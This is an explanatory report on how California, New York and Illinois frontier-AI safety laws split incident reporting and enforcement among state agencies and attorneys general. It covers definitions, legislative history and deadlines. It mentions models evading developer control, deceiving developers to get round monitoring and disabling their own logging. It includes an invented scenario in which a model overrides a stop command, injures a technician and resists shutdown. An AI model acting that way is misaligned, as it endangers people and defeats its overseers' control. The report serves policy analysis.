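# How US State AI Safety Laws Divide Reporting and Enforcement Among State Agencies and Attorneys General

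## What do these laws require, and which state offices are involved?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies that build these models must publish an account of how they manage the risk of mass casualties or very large property damage, and they must report serious incidents to a state office.

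The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) enacted the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Legislators passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025 and replaced it in March 2026 with the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; "RAISE Act" on its own now means the replacement. The third law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or Illinois Act, of July 2026.

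Much of the wording in the California, New York and Illinois laws is identical. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national compliance standard, because developers will run their models in these three states as well as everywhere else. The laws differ most in which state offices carry them out. Developers send their filings to a receiving office, which is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California, the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, in New York, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) in Illinois. In all three states, the attorney general brings the main penalty cases.

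The choice of office matters because these laws rely on government to check what AI companies disclose. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains this approach in SB 53. AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. If the office that receives the disclosures cannot check them, the state has to rely on what the companies claim.

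### Which models and companies the laws cover

All three laws apply to frontier models, which are foundation models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition covers the language model behind a chatbot but not a program that only reads X-rays.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in about 29 days. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning crosses the threshold, though neither stage would alone. The wording is less clear about a company that lightly modifies a very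 large model someone else trained. On one reading, the original run counts towards that company's total.

Compute is a rough proxy for capability. A compute threshold lets a company work out before training starts whether the law will apply, but a more efficiently trained model might fall below the threshold and be just as dangerous. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

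A **frontier developer** is anyone who trains, or starts training, a frontier model. A **large frontier developer** is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a developer with almost no revenue of its own counts as large if its parent company's revenue was above the threshold. The revenue can come from any line of business. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027.

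The heavier duties fall on large developers. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois Act covers. New York's RAISE Act exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research computing venture, and academic research on AI at accredited colleges and universities in the state. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which hardly limits its coverage of widely sold products.

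### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk is the same in all three laws, and most of the duties hang on it. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. "Work" here includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

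- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already find, in substantially similar form, in a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which leaves military and intelligence uses largely outside the definition. Harm from a model working in combination with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage, so a billion-dollar stock market loss after an AI accident would not meet the threshold.

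This narrow definition excludes losses that build up across many unrelated incidents, however large the total. The second kind of conduct also covers only what a model does without human supervision. A criminal who closely directs a model through a cyberattack is arguably supervising it, and the model has not escaped its user's control. On that reading, a human-led attack could cause enormous damage without falling under any of the three headings. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Whether such an episode bears on catastrophic risk depends on how much a human was directing the model and whether harm on the scale of the thresholds was foreseeable.

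The definition is broad in one respect, though. It concerns risk, so a developer has to deal with it before anyone is hurt.

### What developers must do

The three laws share four main duties.

The first is to publish a **frontier AI framework**, a document explaining how a large frontier developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would judge a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). The company must also explain how it handles risk from models it uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

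These laws let each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards but require it to follow them, so a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. One objection is that a company can limit its obligations by promising little. New York's law counters this slightly by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" each one. It is unclear how much weight a court would give that difference.

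Every frontier developer, regardless of size, must also publish a **transparency report** when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Companies that already publish this information in a system card or model card, the technical document that commonly accompanies a release, do not have to publish it again.

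"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company requires no transparency report. But large developers must send the receiving office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

All frontier developers must **report critical safety incidents**, which are four listed kinds of event, including death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. They also must not make **materially false or misleading statements** about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they are following their own framework. A statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

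Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

None of these laws requires developers to get a state office's approval before releasing a model. Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement, in effect a registration, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

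### What the offices ordinarily do

An **emergency management agency** prepares a state for disasters and coordinates the response. Most of IEMA-OHS's work is typical of such an agency. It plans for floods, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks, helps local governments with their own plans, and runs a 24-hour communication centre. Much of the job is getting other people's resources to the right place. Cal OES does similar work in California. It receives AI filings through an existing specialist unit, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The unit's online portal accepts incident reports from developers and the public, as well as the summaries of internal-use risk.

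Agencies like these are used to receiving urgent reports at any hour, but they have less experience supervising companies. Illinois is a partial exception because part of its agency, IEMA-OHS, already oversees hazardous technology in private hands. IEMA-OHS runs the state's radiation safety programmes, inspects and regulates holders of radioactive materials, registers radiation-producing equipment and monitors 11 nuclear power reactors.

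A **state homeland security office** focuses on preventing attacks and protecting critical infrastructure, and tends to work through other bodies. In Illinois, this office and the state's emergency managers are part of one agency, IEMA-OHS. IEMA-OHS describes the office as the central coordinating entity for the state's agencies, commissions and boards, each of which keeps control of its own programmes. New York's comparable body, the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services (DHSES), had a role under the original RAISE Act but lost it in the 2026 replacement.

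A **financial regulator** works with companies much more closely and continuously. It licenses banks and insurers, examines them, writes detailed rules and penalises those that break them. Before the RAISE Act, DFS dealt with frontier AI as a risk to the firms it supervises. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the department urged banks and insurers to keep up with cybersecurity threats and said the launch of powerful new models could require fresh risk assessments. The RAISE Act extends the department's reach from companies that use AI to those that develop it. According to the GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI With Transparency & Reporting Rules*, the department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, presented the new AI office as an extension of its experience in balancing innovation with safeguards. That fairly describes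 the method, but bank supervision does not teach examiners to judge whether a model could evade its developer's control.

The new office inside DFS is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, and it administers the RAISE Act.

An **attorney general** is the state's chief lawyer. *What Attorneys General Do*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), describes the role as counsel to state agencies and legislatures and representative of the public interest. In most states the attorney general leaves local criminal prosecutions to others but, as NAAG says elsewhere, is in charge of all the state's civil legal business. Under the AI laws, an attorney general who believes a large developer has broken the law can sue for a civil penalty, which is money the company pays to the state without any criminal conviction.

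Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?* reports that voters directly elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California, New York and Illinois. MultiState's *AG 101* adds that governors can remove the attorney general at will only in Alaska and Wyoming. Cal OES, DFS and IEMA-OHS, by contrast, belong to the governor's administration. The governor's staff can therefore be reading the incident reports while the attorney general, who may be the governor's political rival, decides whether to sue.

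California also gives a smaller role to its Department of Technology. The department recommends updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, and uses its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* to invite public comment on them.

### Which laws are in force

As of 6 December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (*California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, from the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, 2025).

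**New York's law is not yet in force.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. The changes brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also delayed its effective date from 90 days after becoming law to 1 January 2027, the date given in the codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that DIGIT had already opened registration for large developers.

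**The Illinois Act is not yet in force either.** Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026), and it too takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and commission audits begin on 1 January 2028. From 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must therefore summarise risk assessments made under its framework, a year before Illinois requires the developer to have one. This gap should matter little in practice, since SB 53 already obliges the same companies to publish a framework in California.

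The table shows each office's functions once all three laws are in effect. The offices marked "Limited", Cal OES and IEMA-OHS, lack the general rulemaking power that the RAISE Act gives DIGIT. Both can recognise federal standards as a substitute for state requirements, and IEMA-OHS can also prescribe the form of the disclosure statement. DIGIT and IEMA-OHS can impose penalties themselves only for registration-related failures, including unpaid fees.

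| Function | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | Cal OES | DFS (DIGIT) | IEMA-OHS and attorney general |
| Review incident reports | Cal OES | DFS (DIGIT) | IEMA-OHS and attorney general |
| Register large developers | None | DFS (DIGIT) | IEMA-OHS |
| Make rules | Cal OES (limited) | DFS (DIGIT) | IEMA-OHS (limited) |
| Seek or impose penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general; DFS (DIGIT) for registration | Attorney general; IEMA-OHS for registration |

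## Why did emergency and homeland security offices get this job, and why did New York change its mind?

Legislators in all three states changed who would receive incident reports. California moved the job from the attorney general to Cal OES. New York first gave it to the attorney general and DHSES, then to DFS. Illinois started with IEMA-OHS alone and later added the attorney general. The successive drafts show what changed and roughly when, but much of the evidence for why is circumstantial.

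| Text | Date | Who would receive incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, earlier draft | 2024 | A new Frontier Model Division |
| California SB 1047, as vetoed | September 2024 | Attorney general |
| California SB 53, drafts | July to 2 September 2025 | Attorney general |
| California SB 53, final text | 5 September 2025 | Cal OES |
| Original RAISE Act | June 2025 | Attorney general and DHSES |
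| RAISE Act | March 2026 | DFS |
| Illinois SB 3312, as introduced | 2026 | IEMA-OHS |
| Illinois Act (SB 315) | July 2026 | IEMA-OHS and attorney general |

### California: from a new regulator to Cal OES

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. The draft reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's own administration. Developers would have reported every safety incident to the division and certified their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. The attorney general would have enforced the law, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing. Amendments at that stage put the division under a board.

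Legislators later dropped the division and kept the board. In the version they sent to Governor Newsom, incident reports would have gone to the attorney general, who could also have demanded unredacted copies of companies' safety records. The Board of Frontier Models would have dealt mainly with rules. The Government Operations Agency was to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, and a later text from the California Legislature required the board to approve any such regulation before it took effect. The board would also have helped write safety guidance and auditing standards.

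Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. This objection was about scope and gave Wiener no particular reason to abandon a specialist board, but SB 53 did not bring the board back.

At first, the attorney general replaced it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill that would give the attorney general almost every duty. The office would set up the reporting system, read the reports, receive warnings from employees, sue violators and, from 2027, adjust the definition of a large developer by regulation.

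The committee's staff pointed out that New York's bill required reports within 72 hours, while California's allowed 15 days, and asked whether the attorney general was "the appropriate authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat". They also worried that only the attorney general would see the reports, so officials who could act on a danger might never hear of it.

Wiener agreed to amendments on both points, but neither changed who would receive the reports. Developers would have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general would also be allowed to pass reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies, and would publish an anonymised annual summary.

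The switch to Cal OES came seven weeks later. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September text, still lists the attorney general as the recipient of the reports. Three days later the recipient was Cal OES, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The change came so late that the Senate analysis also reprints a statement from Wiener's office saying that reports go to the attorney general.

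The 5 September amendments also removed the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer" and asked the Department of Technology to advise the legislature instead. They dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty. Companies would no longer have to publish their risk assessments for models used internally, but would send confidential summaries to Cal OES.

### What explains the move to Cal OES?

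The closest thing to an official rationale is one of the law's own findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that timely incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. That fits Cal OES well enough, because emergency offices respond to danger. But the finding concerns the purpose of reporting, and it would fit just as well if the reports went to the attorney general.

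Newsom's signing announcement does not explicitly argue for splitting reporting from enforcement either. It lists the reporting system under "Safety" and the attorney general's penalties under "Accountability", which suggests different jobs for different offices (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

The September committee analysis counts against the idea that the legislature chose Cal OES to get a faster response. In July, committee staff had questioned whether the attorney general could act quickly on urgent incidents. The second Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for the hearing of 11 September, repeats that passage almost word for word, with Cal OES in place of the attorney general. It says law enforcement can respond "swiftly and effectively in ways OES may not". So staff were relying on the 24-hour alert for speed, not on Cal OES,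 and that alert was already in the bill before the recipient changed.

Cost is another possible reason. The attorney general runs the state's Department of Justice, which told legislators that it could not absorb the work. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), dated 20 August, puts the department's estimate at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight staff and outside consultants. The department may therefore have been glad to lose the task. However, the bill left that committee on 29 August, and the attorney general was still the recipient on 2 September.

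The amendment shifted costs from the justice department to Cal OES but did not clearly save the state money. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the amended text, puts Cal OES's possible costs in the low millions of dollars a year, plus a potentially significant sum to set up the reporting system. The justice department's possible costs fell, but would still be at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired enforcement staff.

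The governor's role in negotiating the amendments may matter more. Wiener told the September hearing that he had worked intensively with stakeholders "including the administration" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also said the final changes resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Those changes moved incident reports and advice on definitions from an independently elected attorney general to bodies that answer to the governor.

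It is reasonable to infer that Newsom's administration preferred to keep the information under its own control, but neither Wiener nor Billen explained the choice of Cal OES at the hearing, and nobody on the committee asked them to.

Reporters who did ask about the amendments learned little more. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that Wiener's communications director attributed the changes to discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details less than two weeks after the amendments. When the newspaper asked his staff why the bill had changed and who had edited individual lines, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". The newspaper's follow-up, *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of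 whistleblower protections*, reports that the committee withheld records of its direct communications with Wiener's office, although the law did not require it to withhold them, only permitted it to.

California may also have chosen Cal OES for a more practical reason. The office already had its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Senate floor analysis lists among the relevant existing law. That would have been a convenient place to keep the sensitive technical information in AI companies' new confidential summaries.

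The administration may have chosen Cal OES for its security expertise, but industry groups were not reassured. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations warned that Cal OES would need serious safeguards against criminals and foreign adversaries, and called the quarterly summaries unnecessary.

### New York: why DFS replaced two offices

The original RAISE Act entitled the attorney general and DHSES to the same information. A large developer had to report a safety incident to both within 72 hours of learning of it. Both could also inspect the company's safety and security protocol, the counterpart of California's frontier AI framework. They could see the passages the company had redacted from the public version, except where federal law required the redaction.

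This arrangement avoided one of the problems the California committee had identified. An office with emergency contacts and an office with the power to sue would learn of an incident at the same time, so neither would depend on the other to pass on the report. Each could also check the incident against the company's full safety plan. SB 53 gives California's government no authority to review redactions, a weakness that San Francisco Public Press contrasted with the New York bill.

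The original act also required a developer to report an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risk, told the Public Press that weight theft should be a "huge red flag" for the authorities. Someone with stolen weights could train away the model's safeguards and use it later. An emergency office can do more with such a warning than with a report of harm that has already happened.

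In December 2025, Hochul signed the act, as New York governors often do, on the understanding that legislators would pass agreed changes in the next session. The March 2026 replacement directed incident reports to DFS alone. The attorney general kept the main power to sue but no longer received the reports directly.

Hochul justified the bargain as a whole on grounds of consistency, saying the law built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark. At the time, the federal government was pressing states to hold back on regulating AI. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, backed the agreement, although it replaced most of their text with wording closer to California's. Critics who had found California's law too weak saw this as a move in the wrong direction.

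Consistency with California does not explain why New York chose DFS, though. Cal OES's closest counterpart in New York is DHSES, which was already in the bill. To copy California's division of labour, Hochul could have kept DHSES and removed the attorney general.

The department's own explanation, given by acting superintendent Asrow, was that it has experience balancing innovation with safeguards. This is an argument for a regulator in general, and it includes no example of anything DHSES had done badly or could not have learned to do.

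A likelier explanation is that the job had changed, though this too is inference. Under the original act, the two offices mostly received documents and reports. The act had no mechanism for updating its definitions, which the California committee noted as a difference from SB 53. The replacement requires an office that can register developers, collect fees and write rules. DFS already does all of this for banks and insurers, while an emergency agency would have had to build most of that capacity.

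DFS also had experience with incident reports. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires the firms it supervises to notify it of certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same period New York chose for AI developers.

Politics may have played a part in New York, as it may have in California. In both states, the attorney general lost direct access to incident reports during late negotiations with the governor. At least one governor probably cared who saw the reports first, but two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and legislators in both states left the attorney general in charge of the main penalty cases.

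### Illinois: adding the attorney general

Illinois moved the other way. As introduced, SB 3312 sent incident reports only to IEMA-OHS, much as SB 53 sends them to Cal OES. The text that became law as SB 315 also sends them to the attorney general, and has IEMA-OHS administer the act in consultation with the attorney general.

In California, the attorney general may first learn of an incident when Cal OES chooses to share a report. Illinois requires the company to tell the attorney general directly, so prosecutors there can compare the report with the company's public statements without waiting for another agency to notice a discrepancy.

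The change also brings Illinois close to the original RAISE Act, which paired an emergency and homeland security office with the attorney general. Illinois legislators may have borrowed the idea from New York, or they may have decided that an office expected to bring penalty cases should see the evidence. The difference between the two texts does not show which explanation is right.

Illinois kept IEMA-OHS, whose radiation safety work gives it some of the regulatory experience that Cal OES and DHSES lack. That makes it better suited to an AI safety law than its name suggests, though again this is not a documented reason for the choice.

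### Which type of office suits the work?

Emergency management and homeland security offices already plan for several of the dangers in the definition of catastrophic risk, including weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. If a developer discovered on a Saturday night that someone had used its model to help make a biological weapon, an emergency management agency would have people on duty who know how to reach the police, public health laboratories and hospitals. A homeland security office has contacts in counter-terrorism and critical infrastructure.

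This is a good argument for sending emergency offices urgent warnings, but a weaker one for sending them everything else. California's ordinary deadline is 15 days, so having staff on duty around the clock is of little use for those reports. The urgent 24-hour alert can go to any appropriate authority, so a developer may call the police and file with Cal OES two weeks later. Reviewing a quarterly summary of risks from internal use requires somebody to judge whether the company's tests were any good, which is closer to inspection than to disaster response.

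Emergency offices also cannot bring the main penalty cases, which may be an advantage because a company might speak more freely to an office that will not sue it. American pilots can similarly send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences, rather than to the regulator that does. But companies have little such protection in California, because Cal OES may pass an incident report to other state agencies. A cautious company lawyer would probably assume that the attorney general will eventually read it.

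The main reason to send incident reports to an attorney general is that the office can sue. A report may show that a company ignored its own framework or misled the public about a risk, and an attorney general who receives it directly can start work on a case at once. The attorney general also does not owe the position to the governor, who may want to keep large AI companies in the state.

Most of the work, however, is not litigation. A state could go years without a case and still need someone to read each report, ask what went wrong and warn others. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, California's justice department wanted eight staff for its consumer protection section, made up of attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. Outside consultants would presumably have supplied the knowledge of frontier models. An attorney general who alone receives the reports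 also has reason to hold information closely while building a case, which would worsen the problem of other officials not knowing about a danger.

DFS deals with the same companies year after year, which the other offices mostly don't do. Without waiting for a disaster or a lawsuit, a regulator can ask follow-up questions, compare one developer's filings with another's, and tighten its rules when companies exploit a gap. DFS seems to me the best fit among the existing offices for documents that arrive every quarter.

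Supervising frontier AI differs from supervising banks in several ways. DFS oversees a large banking industry with settled accounting rules, and it can refuse or revoke a bank's licence. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, and the San Francisco Public Press counted five that SB 53 would cover. There is little agreement on how to measure the risks of their models. New York gives DFS a registration scheme for frontier AI, but no licence that it could withhold before a release. DFS also has no emergency role, so an urgent report still has to reach the people who can act on it.

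A specialist body like the one in the early drafts of SB 1047 could have hired people with AI expertise from the start and handled incident reports, guidance and auditing standards in one place. But a new agency takes time to build and gives opponents of a bill something obvious to attack. New York's DIGIT is the closest to such a body, and it has the advantage of a parent department with experience writing rules and collecting fees.

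## Who must be told of an incident, and how quickly?

From 1 January 2027, a company whose frontier model injures somebody may have to report to four state offices. The deadline is 72 hours for DIGIT, IEMA-OHS and the Illinois attorney general, and 15 days for Cal OES. If people are still in danger, the company must also warn an authority that can help, such as the police, within 24 hours. All these duties apply only to critical safety incidents, a category that excludes many alarming events.

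### What counts as a critical safety incident?

All three states use the same definition. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, any of these events is a critical safety incident:

- Weight theft or tampering: someone gets into, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
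- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- Deception of the developer: a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Weight theft, catastrophic harm and loss of control are reportable only after somebody has suffered harm, but deception of the developer can be reportable earlier. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that the deception clause determines whether a company has to report anything before harm occurs.

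For weight theft and loss of control, the definition requires "bodily injury" without the word "serious", so a broken finger might be enough. Damage to property alone can count only as catastrophic harm.

The law does not make clear how much harm counts as "catastrophic harm". Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert help to release a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but only three people fall ill. On a strict reading, the company need not report this, because the harm is far below the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties and so the catastrophic risk has not materialised. A looser reading would require a report because the risk was catastrophic and some harm came of it. The strict reading would also excuse a company from reporting a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that hurt nobody and did $900 million of damage, just short of the $1 billion threshold.

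For deception to count as an incident, the model must deceive the developer, so lying to a customer does not count. If a model switches off its own logging in a scenario that testers built to tempt it to do so, the company need not report it, because evaluations of that kind are excluded. If the model does the same thing during ordinary coding work, the exclusion does not apply. The company must then judge whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and it may be the only party that knows the behaviour happened.

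### When does the clock start?

The ordinary reports have these recipients and deadlines:

| State | Recipient | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | DFS (DIGIT) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has |
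| Illinois | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general | 72 hours | The developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |

The start of each reporting period depends on what the company knows, not on when the incident happens, so two companies with identical accidents could have deadlines months apart.

California's law is the vaguest about when the reporting deadline starts to run. The reporting section of SB 53, reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" but does not define discovery. A company might learn on the first day of the month that its model had injured a worker, but not establish until the 20th that it had lost control of the model. Its lawyers could argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only on the 20th, which would push the deadline into the following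 month. The counterargument is that a company can discover an event before deciding how the law classifies it.

Illinois leaves less room for delay because its test is whether the facts a company has learned would support a reasonable belief, whatever its managers have concluded. The company therefore cannot gain time by postponing their decision.

The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the RAISE Act that governs incident reports, contains both kinds of trigger, joined by "or". A formal determination will usually come after the company has grounds for a reasonable belief, so a company could claim to comply by reporting within 72 hours of the determination. That reading would make the reasonable-belief trigger almost pointless, so it is safer to assume that the 72 hours start with whichever comes first. The distinction matters little to a company that also has to report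 in Illinois, where the reporting period can start only at the earlier event.

A company that uses all the time available could file in New York and Illinois 12 days before it files in California, even if all three deadlines start running at the same time. Many companies will probably file everything at once, since they gain little by withholding from California a report that the other two states already have. Until the New York and Illinois laws take effect, though, California's 15-day limit is the only ordinary deadline in force.

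Under the EU AI Act, the reporting deadline depends on the harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The American laws make only one such distinction, for imminent danger.

A short deadline also doesn't help when nobody has noticed the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Large developers must describe in their frontier AI frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but the laws set no minimum standard for finding them.

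### The 24-hour rule

In all three states, when a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger. Which authority is appropriate depends on the incident, and it need not be the office that receives incident reports. If a model is interfering with a hospital's equipment, for example, it might be best to call the local police and fire departments first.

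The 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only if there is already a critical safety incident, as the laws define it. Suppose a developer finds that a user has obtained expert help from its model in making a biological weapon and plans to release the weapon tomorrow. Nobody has been harmed yet, the model's weights are secure, and the model has not escaped control or deceived the developer. The danger is imminent, but under the text of all three laws there is no critical safety incident, so the 24-hour duty does not apply.

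The company would surely call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to. As written, the rule mostly covers incidents that have already injured someone and may injure others, or deception by a model that puts people in immediate danger.

### Is the ordinary report still due after a 24-hour warning?

A developer that gives the urgent 24-hour warning probably must still file the ordinary report, although the California and New York texts leave some doubt. In both, the duty to report to the receiving office is "subject to" the paragraph containing the 24-hour rule, so a company could argue that the warning replaces the report. Sidhu and colleagues' summary of SB 53 fits this reading, with a developer reporting to Cal OES within 15 days "or" to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

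The wording could equally mean only that a company facing an emergency cannot wait for the ordinary deadline. The ordinary duty covers "any critical safety incident", with no exception for urgent ones. The two reports also go to different recipients, so a company can easily comply with both duties.

The consequences also favour this second reading. If a call to the police replaced the ordinary report, Cal OES would receive reports of the less urgent incidents but might never hear about the most dangerous ones, because SB 53 does not require the police to pass the warning on. Cal OES must also publish yearly information about the incidents it has reviewed, and it would be odd for that information to leave out the emergencies.

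Illinois's law mostly avoids this problem because it omits the words "subject to". Its 24-hour rule follows the 72-hour rule in the same subsection, and nothing there makes either a substitute for the other. In all three states, a company that has already called the police would be wise to also file the ordinary report.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company develops a frontier model at offices in California and New York. Before releasing the model, the company uses it to run materials experiments at a contract laboratory in Illinois. All times below are Illinois time in March 2027, when all three laws will be in force.

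At 4 pm on Friday 5 March, the model ignores a command to stop and keeps a furnace running, and a technician is burned. The laboratory blames a faulty switch and does not tell the developer until after the weekend, so no reporting deadline starts to run yet.

**Monday 8 March, 9 am (hour 0).** The developer receives the laboratory's injury report. One of its engineers compares the report with the model's logs and sees that the model received the stop command and overrode it. The developer now has facts that support a reasonable belief that loss of control caused a bodily injury. The 72-hour reporting periods start in New York and Illinois, and California's 15-day period has probably started too.

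**At 11 am on Monday (hour 2)**, the engineers find that the model is also running a furnace at a second Illinois laboratory, where people are working, and that it is not responding to their attempts to shut it down. This is an imminent risk of serious injury, so the 24-hour reporting period begins. The company calls the local fire department within minutes, and the laboratory evacuates and cuts the power.

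**Tuesday 9 March, 11 am (hour 26).** The 24-hour period ends. One call to the fire department has probably satisfied all three laws, since each requires notice to an authority suited to the incident and none requires that authority to be in the state that enacted the law.

**Tuesday, 5 pm (hour 32).** The company's safety committee formally determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If New York's deadline ran from this decision, the company would have until 5 pm on Friday 12 March, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

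**Thursday 11 March, 9 am (hour 72).** The New York and Illinois reports are due.

**Tuesday 23 March (day 15).** The California report is due, counting from the engineer's discovery. Counting from the committee's decision would add a day.

The company therefore makes five disclosures:

| Disclosure | Recipient | Latest time | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | Local fire department | 9 March, 11 am | None prescribed; here, the location, the danger and how to cut the power |
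| New York report | DIGIT | 11 March, 9 am | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short plain statement, whether it involved internal use |
| Illinois report | IEMA-OHS | 11 March, 9 am | The same four items |
| Illinois report | Attorney general | 11 March, 9 am | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short plain statement |
| California report | Cal OES | 23 March | The same four items as in New York |

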